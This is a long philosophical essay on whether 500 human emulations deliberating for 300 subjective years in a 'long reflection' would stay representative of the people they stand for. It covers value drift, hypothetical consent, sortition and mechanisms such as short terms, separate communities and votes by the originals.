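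Step-by-step approval offers little protection because small losses add up, as they did with Maria's psychological links to the first morning. If each stage keeps 90 percent of the previous stage's commitments and lost commitments never return, the share of the original commitments left after *n* stages is

0.9^*n*

| Stages | Kept from the stage before | Kept from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
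| 6 | 90% | 53% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% |

If the emulations' 300 years consist of 20 stages of 15 years, and a tenth of the remaining commitments are lost in each stage, Maria's successor ends up with about 12 percent of her commitments. For the successor to keep half of them, about 96.6 percent would have to survive each stage.

The percentages don't show which commitments disappear. Armstrong 7 is only six stages from Armstrong 1, so at this rate he would still have more than half of Armstrong 1's commitments. He might still be honest, hard-working and fond of music, but losing the conviction that one should not destroy all life is enough to make him a monster.

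Many of the replies to Armstrong's post try to find the faulty step. One commenter blamed the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague to determine what should be preserved. Another thought the mistake was to widen the circle of concern without asking what the concern was about. If it is about pleasure and pain, it covers animals but not rocks. A third observed that things on either side of a vague boundary can still differ. All three criticisms seem right, and they suggest that a careful thinker would not follow this particular chain. But Armstrong offered it only as an illustration, and a subtler chain might contain no step that anyone could fault at the time.

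Yudkowsky joked in the comments that he would show the machine the sequence as an example of what not to do, and the machine would ask him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. In another commenter's continuation, the human asks to be made a little smarter so he can answer, and the machine asks for the general rule about which upgrades are safe.

Other commenters wanted to keep the early Armstrongs involved. One suggested that Armstrong 2 make his case to Armstrong 1, and that the process continue only if Armstrong 1 accepted his reasons. Another proposed simulating an argument between the first and last versions. If the first was eventually convinced, the last would count as his true successor. If only Armstrong 4 could convince him, the extrapolation would stop there.

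This is a better safeguard than approval at each step, because someone who has not yet changed judges the whole change. But a much cleverer successor could win the argument by manipulation. The second commenter therefore ruled out any method that the other party would consider unfair if he knew the facts. A further reply pointed out that somebody would still have to decide which facts were relevant, which is much of what the process was supposed to work out.

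### Three tests for a good change

These discussions suggest three tests for whether a successor has changed in a good way. The first is whether every stage endorses the next. The second is whether Maria, as she is now, endorses the final result. The third is whether the final successor is glad of the changes that produced it.

The tests can conflict. Suppose people approve of a successor who shares at least 80 percent of their commitments and reject one who shares less. If each stage keeps 90 percent of the previous stage's commitments, every stage approves of the next, so a chain of 20 stages passes the step-by-step test. But Maria would approve of only the first two successors, who share 90 and 81 percent of her commitments. She would reject the third, who shares 73 percent. For her to approve of the 20th, each stage would have to keep about 98.9 percent.

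Approval in hindsight is the easiest test to pass, because the successor judges the changes by the values those changes produced. Armstrong 7 would presumably be grateful that he had stopped preferring people to rocks. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives some support for consulting the later person, since it argues that what counts is how someone feels about a life while leading it. That is a plausible view of how well the successor's own life is going, but it doesn't follow that Maria should want to become that person, or that anyone else should take the successor's advice.

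The starting person's veto would prevent Armstrong 7, but it would also prevent much real progress. One commenter noted that a committed racist would never accept a version of his values without the racism, and suggested letting a person's values move two or three steps beyond what he would accept now as a compromise. Another commenter compared Armstrong to children who foresee that as adults they will care more about work than play, and set out to solve the problem of growing up.

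Four cases show how the verdicts can differ:

| Change | Approved at each step | Approved by the starting person | Approved looking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong comes to prefer rocks to life | Yes | No | Yes |
| A racist gradually comes to regard all people as equals | Yes | No | Yes |
| A woman who wants to know the truth refuses for a time to hear her critics, is made to listen, and is later grateful | No | Yes | Yes |
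| A man trains himself to stop grieving, as he planned, and later wishes he still could | Yes | Yes | No |

The three tests give the same results for Armstrong and the racist, though Armstrong's change is a catastrophe and the racist's is a great improvement. No combination of the tests can distinguish the two changes, so we would have to look at the reasons for each. The racist, for example, might have believed that some groups were less intelligent or felt less pain, and changed his mind when he learned that this was false. A commenter who made a similar comparison argued that Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the outcome until he has gone through all the arguments. On this view, the starting person's approval matters only once he understands what his successor understands.

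That proposal works well when the successor has moved only a little from the starting person and an hour's explanation may be enough, but it defeats its own purpose when the successor has moved much further. If Maria needs 300 years of study to follow her emulation's reasons, the woman who finally gives or refuses approval will be another 345-year-old deliberator. The further the successor has moved, the closer the starting person's veto after an explanation comes to being approval at each step.

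Some racists might keep their contempt even after correcting all their false beliefs, and one commenter accepted that such a person's extrapolated values might remain racist. Anyone who says this person should change anyway is applying a standard that does not come from the person's own idealised self.

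## When the loss of resemblance matters

How much it matters that the 500 no longer resemble the public depends on what the public wants from them. It might want them to find moral truths, to show what present people would want on reflection, to give each outlook a fair share of influence, or to authorise a decision that binds everyone. Similarly, a racist who keeps his contempt after correcting all his false beliefs is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn moral truths from idealised selves, but not for someone who only wants to know what he would think.

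| Purpose | Must the 500 resemble the public at the start? | Must they resemble it at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding moral truths | No, though varied starting views may help | No |
| Showing what people would want on reflection | Yes, if starting differences persist | No |
| Giving each outlook a fair share of influence | Yes | Yes, in the outlooks they speak for |
| Authorising a decision that binds everyone | Resemblance is not enough | Resemblance is not enough |

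### Finding moral truths

Suppose that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and that 300 years of study help people to find them. If 30 percent of the public hold the right view about how to treat animals, and 90 percent of the emulations end up holding it, the 60-point gap is a success. Similarly, people don't reject a proof because the mathematicians who found it have different views about prime numbers from the public. On this argument, it would be disappointing if the emulations still resembled the public at the end, and it wouldn't matter whether they did at the start.

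But a change of view can look like progress when it isn't. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity is likely to steer itself towards a very good future, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that past moral change naturally looks like improvement to people now, because it produced the values by which they judge it. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone who knew only the opinions of 1850 and of today might think a better argument had changed Mormons' minds. The 500 could also come to agree because disagreeing had become uncomfortable.

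The argument also removes the reason for choosing participants by lottery. Lafont objects that if only the truth matters, the organisers should recruit whoever is best at finding it. She adds that considered public opinion on contested issues differs so much between countries that it can't all be right, so being typical of a population is no sign of being correct.

The lottery therefore needs its own defence, and one candidate is that it brings together people who make different mistakes. Suppose that each of five moral traditions has an independent 30 percent chance of a blind spot that leads all its followers to the wrong answer on a given question. A panel of experts from one tradition has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, however many experts it includes. If a panel draws equally on all five traditions and takes a vote, it is wrong only when at least three have the blind spot, a chance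 of about 16 percent. If a tradition without the blind spot can always persuade the others, the panel is wrong only when all five have it, a chance of 0.3 to the power of 5, or about 0.2 percent.

These figures depend on the traditions being independent, and human traditions probably share some errors. If nearly everyone undervalues other species, for example, variety among people offers little protection. Variety also stops helping once the members have absorbed one another's assumptions. The argument supports a diverse group more than a representative one. A lottery will usually miss an outlook that one person in a thousand holds, so organisers who cared only about catching errors would seek out such people.

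A better defence is that nobody knows how to identify moral experts. We can judge engineers by whether their bridges stand, but we have no such test for people who say how much distant future lives matter. Whoever chose the experts would probably choose people who already shared their views. A lottery prevents this, and Lafont herself values random selection because it stops politicians and organised interests from capturing a mini-public. This is a good reason to start with a representative sample, but not a reason to want it to stay representative.

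### Finding what present people would want

If the purpose is to learn what the living would want on reflection, the 500 stand in for everyone who did not deliberate. The accuracy of the starting sample can then matter a great deal, depending on whether long deliberation makes views converge, preserves their differences or lets them drift.

Suppose the question is whether to settle other star systems, and 70 percent of the public are religious. The table compares final support for settlement in a sample that is also 70 percent religious and in a skewed sample that is 40 percent religious.

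| Long-run pattern | 70% religious at the start | 40% religious at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence on a mixed verdict, whatever people believed at first | 45% | 45% |
| Persistent differences | 45% | 30% |
| Drift | 15% in one run, 80% in another | Equally unpredictable |

In the second row, 60 percent of people who began religious end up in favour, along with 10 percent of the others. The representative sample gives 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10, or 45 percent, and the skewed one gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10, or 30 percent. A lottery therefore prevents a 15-point error if differences persist. It makes no difference if everyone converges, and it can't correct the drift of a single community. Since nobody can know the pattern in advance, a representative start is a sensible precaution. The 500 don't have to match the public at the end in any of these cases.

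Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to doubt that people would converge. Some of the things people agree on today, such as the value of health and wealth, are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support curing malaria. If people had much greater power over their own minds, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which would leave hardly any preferences to satisfy. They compare moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but small differences in direction can leave them far apart after 100 miles.

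Even two people who both became classical utilitarians might disagree about what to do with a galaxy. They would also have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. If no independent moral facts settle such questions, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach the same answers.

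Their argument mainly concerns people who reflect separately, each with AI advisers they chose. The 500 share a library and live together, so they would probably agree more than people reflecting separately. But some of that extra agreement would come from their shared surroundings, and that part would be weak evidence of what people elsewhere would have wanted.

What people would want on reflection can also differ from what they want now. In an example from the Forethought essay, you are about to buy your partner a birthday present. You suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money differently, because you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's. You might well buy the present anyway. The living would face the same kind of choice even if the report from the 500 were perfectly accurate.

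### Giving each outlook a fair share

A lottery is also fair. Each outlook gets members roughly in proportion to its followers, and nobody's opinion counts for more because they are rich or work for the organisers. Yudkowsky defends equal inclusion by imagining that members of al-Qaeda are programming a powerful AI and want to avoid a disastrous mistake. An outsider could not persuade them to adopt his morality, but he might persuade them to consult everyone. They would want him to do the same if he were the programmer, so he should follow the advice he would give them.

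If fairness requires only an equal chance to persuade, the 500 need to resemble the public only at the start. People whose outlook had its proper number of advocates were treated fairly, even if it lost the argument. People usually think about debates this way. This standard seems less fair when the 500 are deciding how to divide something up, because the people outside still hold the outlook that their representatives have abandoned.

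Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how groups with different values could both do well by trading. Suppose that 90 percent of people care mostly about our own galaxy, which provides 95 of the 100 points of value they see in the universe. The other 10 percent want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings, so to them the Milky Way alone is worth almost nothing. Each group scores the outcomes on its own scale:

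| Arrangement | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The majority decides everything | 100 | 0 |
| Each group gets a proportional share of every galaxy | 90 | 10 |
| The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the rest | 95 | Nearly 100 |

Trade is better for both groups than a proportional split. But the majority does best if it doesn't have to bargain, so the minority gets its galaxies only if someone in the negotiation controls its share and still wants them. Among the 500, about 50 emulations would start with the minority's outlook. If other members converted all of them by the year 200, the community could vote unanimously for the majority's plan, and about 800 million living people would lose nearly everything they hoped for.

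An advocate could reply that the members who changed their minds now have more accurate views. That may be true, but this reply changes the aim from sharing influence to finding the truth. Someone who wants each living outlook to keep a fair share of influence has to check whether any of the 500 still represent it when deliberation ends.

Preferences can also be weighted by their strength, not just by how many people hold them. Yudkowsky would let a strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of humanity counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. To apply that rule, the organisers would have to know how strongly the originals feel, and after 300 years the emulations would be poor evidence of that.

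### Whether hypothetical agreement can bind anyone

Someone who wants the verdict to bind everyone might argue that the living would have agreed to it if they had deliberated too. Philosophers have debated such hypothetical agreements at length, mostly in response to John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they temporarily knew nothing of their own talents, tastes and convictions, a situation he called the original position.

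The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In one of his examples, poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and another refuses because he is about to win. The first player can say that the other would have agreed, if asked before the game, to a rule that such hands be abandoned. But this only draws attention to how sensible the rule is. If the winning player can show that it is not sensible, no promise binds him to it, because he never made one.

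Dworkin also imagines a man who would have sold a painting for 100 dollars on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. A court can't fairly make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. This example is a weaker objection to relying on the 500, because the seller would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas the emulations agree after learning more.

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (David Enoch, 2017) gives a closer example. You are about to step onto an unstable bridge, and a bystander who doesn't speak your language holds you back. You would have agreed if you had known about the danger, and this seems to help justify the restraint. But you already wanted not to fall. You can also confirm that the bystander was right as soon as an interpreter arrives, while Maria might need 300 years to confirm that her emulation was right.

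Enoch also sets out the objection that hypothetical consent does not itself justify anything. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live and return to the people she loves. Those facts already seem to justify the transfusion, so her hypothetical consent looks like a by-product of them. Likewise, if the emulations would all accept a policy because it prevents great suffering, preventing that suffering justifies the policy and their agreement adds nothing to the justification. At most, their agreement would be evidence that the policy is justified, useful to people who cannot assess the reasons for themselves.

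Enoch's own defence separates two things people want when they ask for control over their lives: sovereignty, which is having the final say, and non-alienation, which is living in a way that fits their deepest commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes secure non-alienation but never sovereignty. Suppose the unconscious patient belongs to a church that forbids transfusions. Even a doctor who thinks the church is wrong has some reason to ask what she would have said, because a transfusion would make her life alien to her.

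This seems to be the best reply to Dworkin, but it does little to help the 500. Hypothetical consent protects Maria from alienation only if it comes from commitments she has. If her emulation agrees to a policy because of convictions it acquired in its third century of deliberation, imposing that policy on Maria could make her life more alien to her.

Other defenders claim less for hypothetical consent. The philosopher Cynthia Stark, in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy*, accepts that it may not create an obligation to obey, but argues that it can still make political arrangements legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* presents Rawls's device as a point of view from which to reason about justice. In a passage Dworkin quotes, Rawls says the imaginary agreement should interest us because we accept the conditions built into it, or could be persuaded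 to. An advocate of the 500 could say the same about fair debate, full information and plenty of time. But people might readily accept those conditions and still object to three centuries of life as software, so the appeal to shared conditions weakens as the process becomes stranger.

On another view, people can be bound if they *ought* to have consented. *Against Normative Consent* (2016) illustrates this with someone who urgently needs medical help and has to use your car. You may have a duty to agree, and on this view the terms apply to you even if you refuse. The example works because refusing would obviously be wrong, but in the case of the 500, living people dispute that refusing would be wrong.

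A decision is therefore binding only if the living authorise it, before or after hearing the verdict. They might insist on a representative sample before agreeing, but the authority would come from their agreement. Even their agreement has limits. Bas van der Vossen, in *Consent to Unjust Institutions*, discusses Rawls's claim that nobody can acquire an obligation to an autocratic and arbitrary government, even by consenting to it. If Rawls was right, a worldwide vote to obey the 500 whatever they decided would not oblige anyone to carry out a seriously unjust verdict.

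### Who would have to accept a long reflection

Ord pictures the long reflection as a task for all of humanity, which avoids some of these difficulties. An early statement in *Quotes about the long reflection* recommends it as a goal that people with very different values could support without first agreeing on the purpose of civilisation, since the reflection would be meant to work that out.

MacAskill's later *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) widens the idea by treating the long reflection as one proposal for "viatopia", his name for a halfway stage at which society is on course for one of the best possible outcomes, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. Such a society would keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. He expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to our more enlightened descendants.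 The 500 could contribute to the continuing debate in a viatopia, but requiring everyone to accept their answer would close off the options he wants to keep.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people would defer to such an answer. In their 2025 essay, they suspect that most people today would find open-ended moral reflection senseless, expect it not to change their views, or see their idealised selves as undesirably alien. They think partial agreement combined with trade is a more likely route to a very good future than general convergence. They also warn that concentrating power in a few hands makes it less likely that anyone in power will support the correct moral view. This is a reason not to let 500 people make the final decision, however the organisers choose them.

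Robin Hanson (2021) attacks the plan more directly in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that small choices constantly add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only guarded against nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block that decision, and the reflection might last forever.

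Some participants in that discussion argue that the alternatives are worse, since without a pause humanity might die out or lose its values to competition. Another would allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. One response was that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if one ignores how difficult the reversal would be. That seems right, so defenders need to say how hard to reverse a change must be before it is forbidden.

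Using emulations weakens Hanson's argument about world government, because the outside world would have to postpone its largest decisions for about four months instead of 300 years. His worry about the ending would still apply inside the simulation, where the 500 might come to love deliberating and never agree to stop, or a few members might block any final report. A fixed deadline would solve this, but they might have to stop before they had finished.

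Another objection, which *Long reflection* attributes to Felix Stocker and Hanson, is that humanity could not make itself safe enough to reflect without first making irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and enhanced minds. The compressed version has a smaller form of the same problem, because someone would have to decide to create human emulations and give them a special role before the 500 could advise on whether that was wise.

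A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* raises a different worry, that human deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition. The norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. If the commenter is right, a community sheltered from competition might reason worse over the centuries. But competition also spreads ideas that help win wars, whether or not they are true, so removing it could just as well improve the community's reasoning.

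### A conclusion the originals abhor

Suppose the 500 report that humanity should have no more biological children, so that everyone born from now on would be digital. Nearly all their originals are horrified. Outside philosophers spend a year checking the arguments and cannot find a mistake.

For someone looking for moral truth, the horror settles little. Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The failure to find a mistake also settles little, because the 500 have had far more practice at arguing. Suppose an outsider gives the conclusion a 10 percent chance of being true before looking at the arguments. If it is true, the philosophers will almost certainly (99 percent) fail to refute it. If it is false, they might still fail 80 percent of the time. The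 probability that it is true, given that they failed, is then

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.12

The year of scrutiny has raised the outsider's probability that the conclusion is true from 10 percent to 12. If the philosophers would have missed only 20 percent of false conclusions, their failure to refute this one would have raised the probability to about 35 percent. Their failure is weaker evidence for the conclusion when the gap in skill is greater.

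The verdict could also accurately describe what the originals would come to want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare persuading people with such arguments to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. He might have agreed after enough education, so his bafflement would not show that the prediction was wrong. The organisers would learn more by checking whether separate communities had reached the same conclusion.

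The verdict fails as a division of influence because it leaves nothing for people who want biological children. It also cannot bind them, because they have not agreed to it, and being unable to refute an argument does not amount to agreeing. Yudkowsky says that the machine's conclusions under his own proposal would have "no moral authority", and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match them.

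Lafont's advice for ordinary mini-publics would still be useful here. She thinks that when a mini-public disagrees with most citizens, those citizens should see this as a reason to reconsider their opinion, but should not treat the mini-public as decisive. The few living people who already favoured the conclusion could cite the 500 as independent evidence that their view deserves a hearing.

### A conclusion they welcome for other reasons

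Now suppose the 500 recommend leaving other star systems untouched, and 80 percent of the living are delighted. Most of these people believe that God made the heavens and did not mean humans to own them. Most of the emulations began with the same belief but gave it up in their second century. They now recommend restraint because they think no existing society is wise enough to settle a galaxy.

A survey covering only the policy would find that the emulations and the public agreed. But the emulations began with the same faith as the public and lost it after long reflection, which counts against the public's religious reasons for the policy. The policy may still be right, though the public should not treat the emulations' verdict as confirmation of its religious view.

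The verdict may be right about what people would want on this question but misleading about the next one. If a wiser society developed, the emulations would favour settlement and most of the living would still oppose it. Anyone who had let the 500 handle later decisions because of the earlier agreement would be shocked.

If the aim is fair shares, the result is acceptable to the 80 percent. The rest may have wanted some of those star systems, so they would need their own advocates. If the 500 went on to bargain over particular systems, the religious majority would need advocates too, because emulations that no longer think the heavens sacred might trade those systems away for little in return.

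The decision has a better claim to authority than the abhorrent one because most people support it. *Legitimacy as Affirmation* argues that citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to use its coercive power against them. If something similar holds for a single policy, the 80 percent have licensed this one, and it doesn't matter that the 500 no longer share their reasons. The other 20 percent have not licensed it. The majority's approval would also count for less if the organisers had published the recommendation without the reasons, because many people would have approved it believing that the 500 still shared their faith.

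## Procedures that would keep deliberators tied to their originals

Publishing the emulations' reasons along with their recommendation would have spared the religious majority that mistake. Organisers could also build checks into the deliberation to stop the emulations from moving far from their originals, or to let everyone see when they do. These checks are of little use to someone who only wants the 500 to find moral truths, but they could help with the other purposes. Each check takes time or computing power, or limits how deeply the emulations can think.

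### Short terms and fresh copies

Each emulation could serve for a few years instead of 300. Technicians would keep the initial scans, run one copy of each person for a term, save what the group had written, and start new copies from the same scans. No deliberator would have more than a few years of experience that the original person lacked.

Political theorists already argue for short terms, mainly because they think long terms concentrate power. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, criticise a plan by John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright to fill one chamber of a legislature by lottery, with members serving for five years, or for two years with an option to renew. Owen and Smith expect a few members to collect the important committee posts and dominate the rest, so the equality created by the lottery would not last the full term. Lobbyists, journalists and people offering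 bribes would then know whom to target, and the members would have no party to discipline or protect them.

Ancient Athens combined the lottery with rapid turnover. Its Council, which also had 500 members, served for one year, and nobody could sit on it more than twice. About a third of all citizens served on it at some point. Fifty members at a time handled the main business for a tenth of the year, and a new lottery chose a chairman each day. For the courts, the city drew 6,000 citizens a year and assigned them by lot to juries of 501 to 1,501, which sat for one day.

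Owen and Smith would revive much of this. They propose a pool of 6,000 citizens, replaced every year or two. Lotteries would draw 150 to 300 people from the pool for each assembly, and each assembly would deal with one issue. Owen and Smith see no reason for terms of several years, because the longest citizens' assemblies have needed no more than 25 days of meetings.

Bribery is a small danger for the 500, since hardly anyone outside could talk with them. Domination from within is a larger danger, because a persuasive member could lead the community for two centuries. Short terms would remove her after a few years and would also limit the loss of memories and attachments, a problem Owen and Smith had no need to consider.

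Fresh copies of the same people would have the same gaps in experience every term. The organisers could instead hold a new lottery for each term, as Athens did. With five-year terms, 300 years would involve 60 groups of 500, or 30,000 people. Any single group would probably miss a view that one adult in a thousand holds, but about 23 of the 60 would include someone who held it.

Either version leaves the organisers with tens of thousands of retired emulations. Keeping them all running would take far more computing. Deleting them might amount to killing them, and storing them indefinitely may be little better for them. A person might agree to be copied once for a long and interesting task but refuse to be copied 60 times for short ones.

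### What a written record can carry

Short-lived deliberators have to learn what earlier groups worked out, and the more there is to learn, the less time they have to add anything. Athenian juries avoided this problem because each case ended the same day.

Suppose that studying earlier work takes 5 percent of the time it took to produce. If earlier groups have done *W* years of work and each term lasts *T* years, the next group spends 0.05*W* years studying and has *T* − 0.05*W* years left for new work. The total after *n* terms is then

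*W* = 20*T* × (1 − 0.95^*n*)

The table combines this with the earlier example, in which a person each year loses 3 percent of her remaining psychological links to the first morning.

| Length of term | Links to the first morning at the end of a term | New work done in 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 20 years |
| 5 years | 86% | 95 years |
| 10 years | 74% | 157 years |
| 20 years | 54% | 215 years |
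| 300 years | 0.01% | 300 years |

On these assumptions, five-year terms lose about two-thirds of the new thinking but keep most of each person's links. That looks like a good trade for anyone who cares about the link to present people. The 5 percent figure is a guess, and good textbooks might lower it, since students now learn in a year mathematics that took generations to develop.

Moral understanding may be harder to pass on. A newcomer may read that the third group came to distrust its first impressions of other species, read the arguments that led there, and accept the conclusion without developing the habit of noticing when her own first impressions mislead her. She might then misapply the conclusion to a case the third group never discussed.

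The record can also drift even though the people do not, because each group would inherit the last one's vocabulary and its choice of which questions were worth asking. Owen and Smith face a related difficulty over who would set the agenda. They suggest that this task may require the small numbers, long service and specialisation that they want to avoid, so they leave it to some other body. For the emulations, that body might be a permanent staff of archivists, who would then have more influence than any deliberator.

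Fresh readers provide one safeguard. In Armstrong's chain, each version approved the next after taking on the values of the one before. A copy from the first morning would instead judge every conclusion from the original's standpoint. If each new group of copies studied the same case and accepted it, that would be much better evidence than a chain of approvals. The organisers would have to show the readers the arguments before the verdict, since people may defer to a conclusion that 20 earlier groups have endorsed.

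Organisers could also separate the people who develop proposals from the people who judge them. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) recommends that large, short-term juries choose between options proposed by elected legislators, partly because existing designs for citizen bodies risk becoming polarised, insular and corrupt. In the emulated version, long-lived deliberators could argue for competing conclusions before juries of fresh copies. That would keep the 300 years of uninterrupted thought, though the jurors would depend on the advocates to report what they had learned in that time.

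### Separate communities

Running several isolated communities would guard against an accident in any one community's history, and would recover some of the precision lost when people influence one another. Ten communities would need ten times as much computing as one. They would also have to stay isolated until they report, because exchanging arguments would make them partly one community.

Disagreement among them would be easy to interpret: at least some of their conclusions depended on chance or on differences in how they began. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a shared bias would produce it too. Suppose a yes-or-no question has an answer that the public would reach after unbiased deliberation. There is a 10 percent chance that something in the shared environment pushes every community to the wrong answer. Otherwise, each community independently has a 70 percent chance of reaching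 the right one. All ten then agree. Without the bias, that would happen only about 3 percent of the time, so the probability of a shared bias is now

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7^10) = 0.80

Agreement has raised the probability of bias from 10 to 80 percent. If an unbiased community would be right 95 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 16 percent, because unanimity would be much less surprising without bias. So whether unanimity is reassuring depends on how reliable a single community would be on that kind of question, which the comparison was supposed to reveal.

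Shared preparation is one possible source of agreement. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that discussion narrowed the range of opinion in groups under all three conditions, but most strongly where members had first prepared with an AI reflection tool. The direction of opinion change did not differ between conditions, so there was no sign that the tool had steered people towards one side. The paper suggests that reflection may have prepared people for deeper consensus, but preparing in the same way may also have made it easier for them to agree. Ten communities with the same library would share much of their preparation.

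The pattern of individual changes can also help distinguish conformity from reconsideration. Goyal and colleagues compare a group in which everyone moves the same proportion of the way towards the average with one in which sceptics become supporters and supporters become sceptics. Both groups can end with the same spread of opinion, but conformity would produce the first pattern, while the second suggests that people reconsidered. In their 2023 poll of 1,529 participants, deliberation reshuffled opinions more than repeated surveying alone did on 93 percent of questions. But a reshuffle does not rule out a shared bias, since misleading evidence can also make people reconsider.

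A better precaution is to make the communities differ on purpose. A separate team could design each one, and they could have different libraries, teachers, climates and ways of making decisions. If the communities still agreed, fewer shared causes could explain their agreement.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) made a small-scale comparison between chatbot conversations and Deliberative Polls. In the study, 4,088 Americans discussed one of 12 topics with one of six AI chatbots, or chatted about travel as a control. The topics covered 65 proposals from earlier Deliberative Polls. Ten minutes with a chatbot tended to move average opinion in the same direction as a full poll had, while the travel conversations showed no such link. The six chatbots also had very similar effects, but this is weaker evidence than the agreement between two processes as different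 as a chatbot conversation and a poll, because the chatbots' developers may have trained them on much the same text.

All emulations would share the experience of living as software, however varied their libraries were, so the organisers would need to compare them with people who have bodies.

### Reports and votes by the originals

The originals could provide that comparison if the emulations reported to them regularly and they voted on whether the deliberation was still going in a direction they could accept. At a thousandfold speed-up, the timing is awkward. A 30-day public vote lasts

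30 × 1,000 = 30,000 subjective days

which is about 82 years. An emulation that asked a question at 45 would get the answer at 127. The entire deliberation has room for only three such votes, one after another, and each result would concern a debate that had probably ended decades earlier.

Pausing the emulations solves this. Technicians would save the state of the simulation, hold the vote and then restart the simulation, and no time would pass for the emulations. People outside the simulation would have to wait instead. This table shows the total clock time if every vote takes 30 days.

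| Interval between votes | Number of votes | Total clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 subjective years | 3 | 200 days |
| 25 subjective years | 12 | 1.3 years |
| 10 subjective years | 30 | 2.8 years |
| 1 subjective year | 300 | 25 years |

A vote after every 25 years of deliberation seems practical. Voting after every year of deliberation would reduce the effective speed-up from 1,000 to about 12 and require the public to vote every month for a generation. Running the emulations at ordinary speed during each vote would take no longer than pausing them and would let them answer voters' questions.

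Reading would limit the originals more than voting would. An annual report from the emulations would arrive every 8.8 hours, and faster AI mediators would not reduce the work of keeping up. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives, points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on.

People could send AI agents to follow the reports for them. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that deliberated on behalf of 746 people. The participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part directly, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. An agent had more influence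 if its owner told it to be wordier or less cooperative. For the 500, such agents would be a second layer of stand-ins, and somebody would also have to check that they still spoke for their owners.

The organisers also have to decide what triggers a public vote. Owen and Smith admire a rule at the Leeds University students' union, under which a proposal passes if 75 percent of a mini-public support it, fails if fewer than 25 percent do, and otherwise goes to a binding referendum. This works well when the mini-public resembles the voters. But suppose 70 percent of the public and only 20 percent of the emulations support a proposal to keep humanity's biological form. The proposal would fail without a referendum, despite the large gap between the two groups. A better rule for the emulations would trigger a vote whenever their answers differed from the public's by more than some fixed amount.

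Asking only the 500 originals would be quicker than asking the world, but reading the reports would change them too. After three months they might know more about the subject than anyone else and no longer be typical of the public. One remedy is to send the reports to 250 of them, chosen at random, and compare their answers with those of the other 250, who would receive none. With groups that small, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could easily be due to chance.

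Votes would keep the emulations answerable to living people but, like the starting person's veto, could also block moral progress. A lost vote would do less damage if it only paused the deliberation until the emulations had explained themselves.

### Arguments in place of verdicts

Lafont's 2017 essay sets out three ways for a mini-public to help citizens without deciding for them. Which one applies depends on how the mini-public's conclusions compare with public opinion and existing policy.

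In the contestatory use, a minority cites a mini-public that came to share its view. Supporters of an unpopular conclusion could cite the 500 in the same way. Lafont would let campaigners include such findings in briefs to the United States Supreme Court. She also suggests that a mini-public might meet routinely in cases about groups that have historically faced discrimination. The court would not have to follow the mini-public's conclusion, since a majority can remain hostile to an unpopular group even after deliberating.

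In the vigilant use, the mini-public and the public agree, but the law does not reflect their view. Lafont's example is background checks on gun sales, which she says 85 percent of Americans support but the legislature has not enacted. Politicians can dismiss a popular policy by claiming that voters don't understand its consequences. A mini-public can examine that claim, and citizens will either learn about consequences they had missed or have grounds to reject the politicians' excuse.

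The anticipatory use covers matters on which most people have no opinion because they don't know that anything is at stake, such as gene editing or the terms of a trade agreement. A mini-public's main job would be to identify the decisions that citizens need to know about, so that the public can debate them before it is too late.

The emulations could serve all three purposes, though not equally well. Their value to a dissenting minority depends on whether other people can understand why the emulations changed their minds. As a check on politicians, they could show that a popular policy, such as a ban on private missions to settle other star systems, keeps its support after centuries of scrutiny, but they would also need to show that it does so for reasons the public shares.

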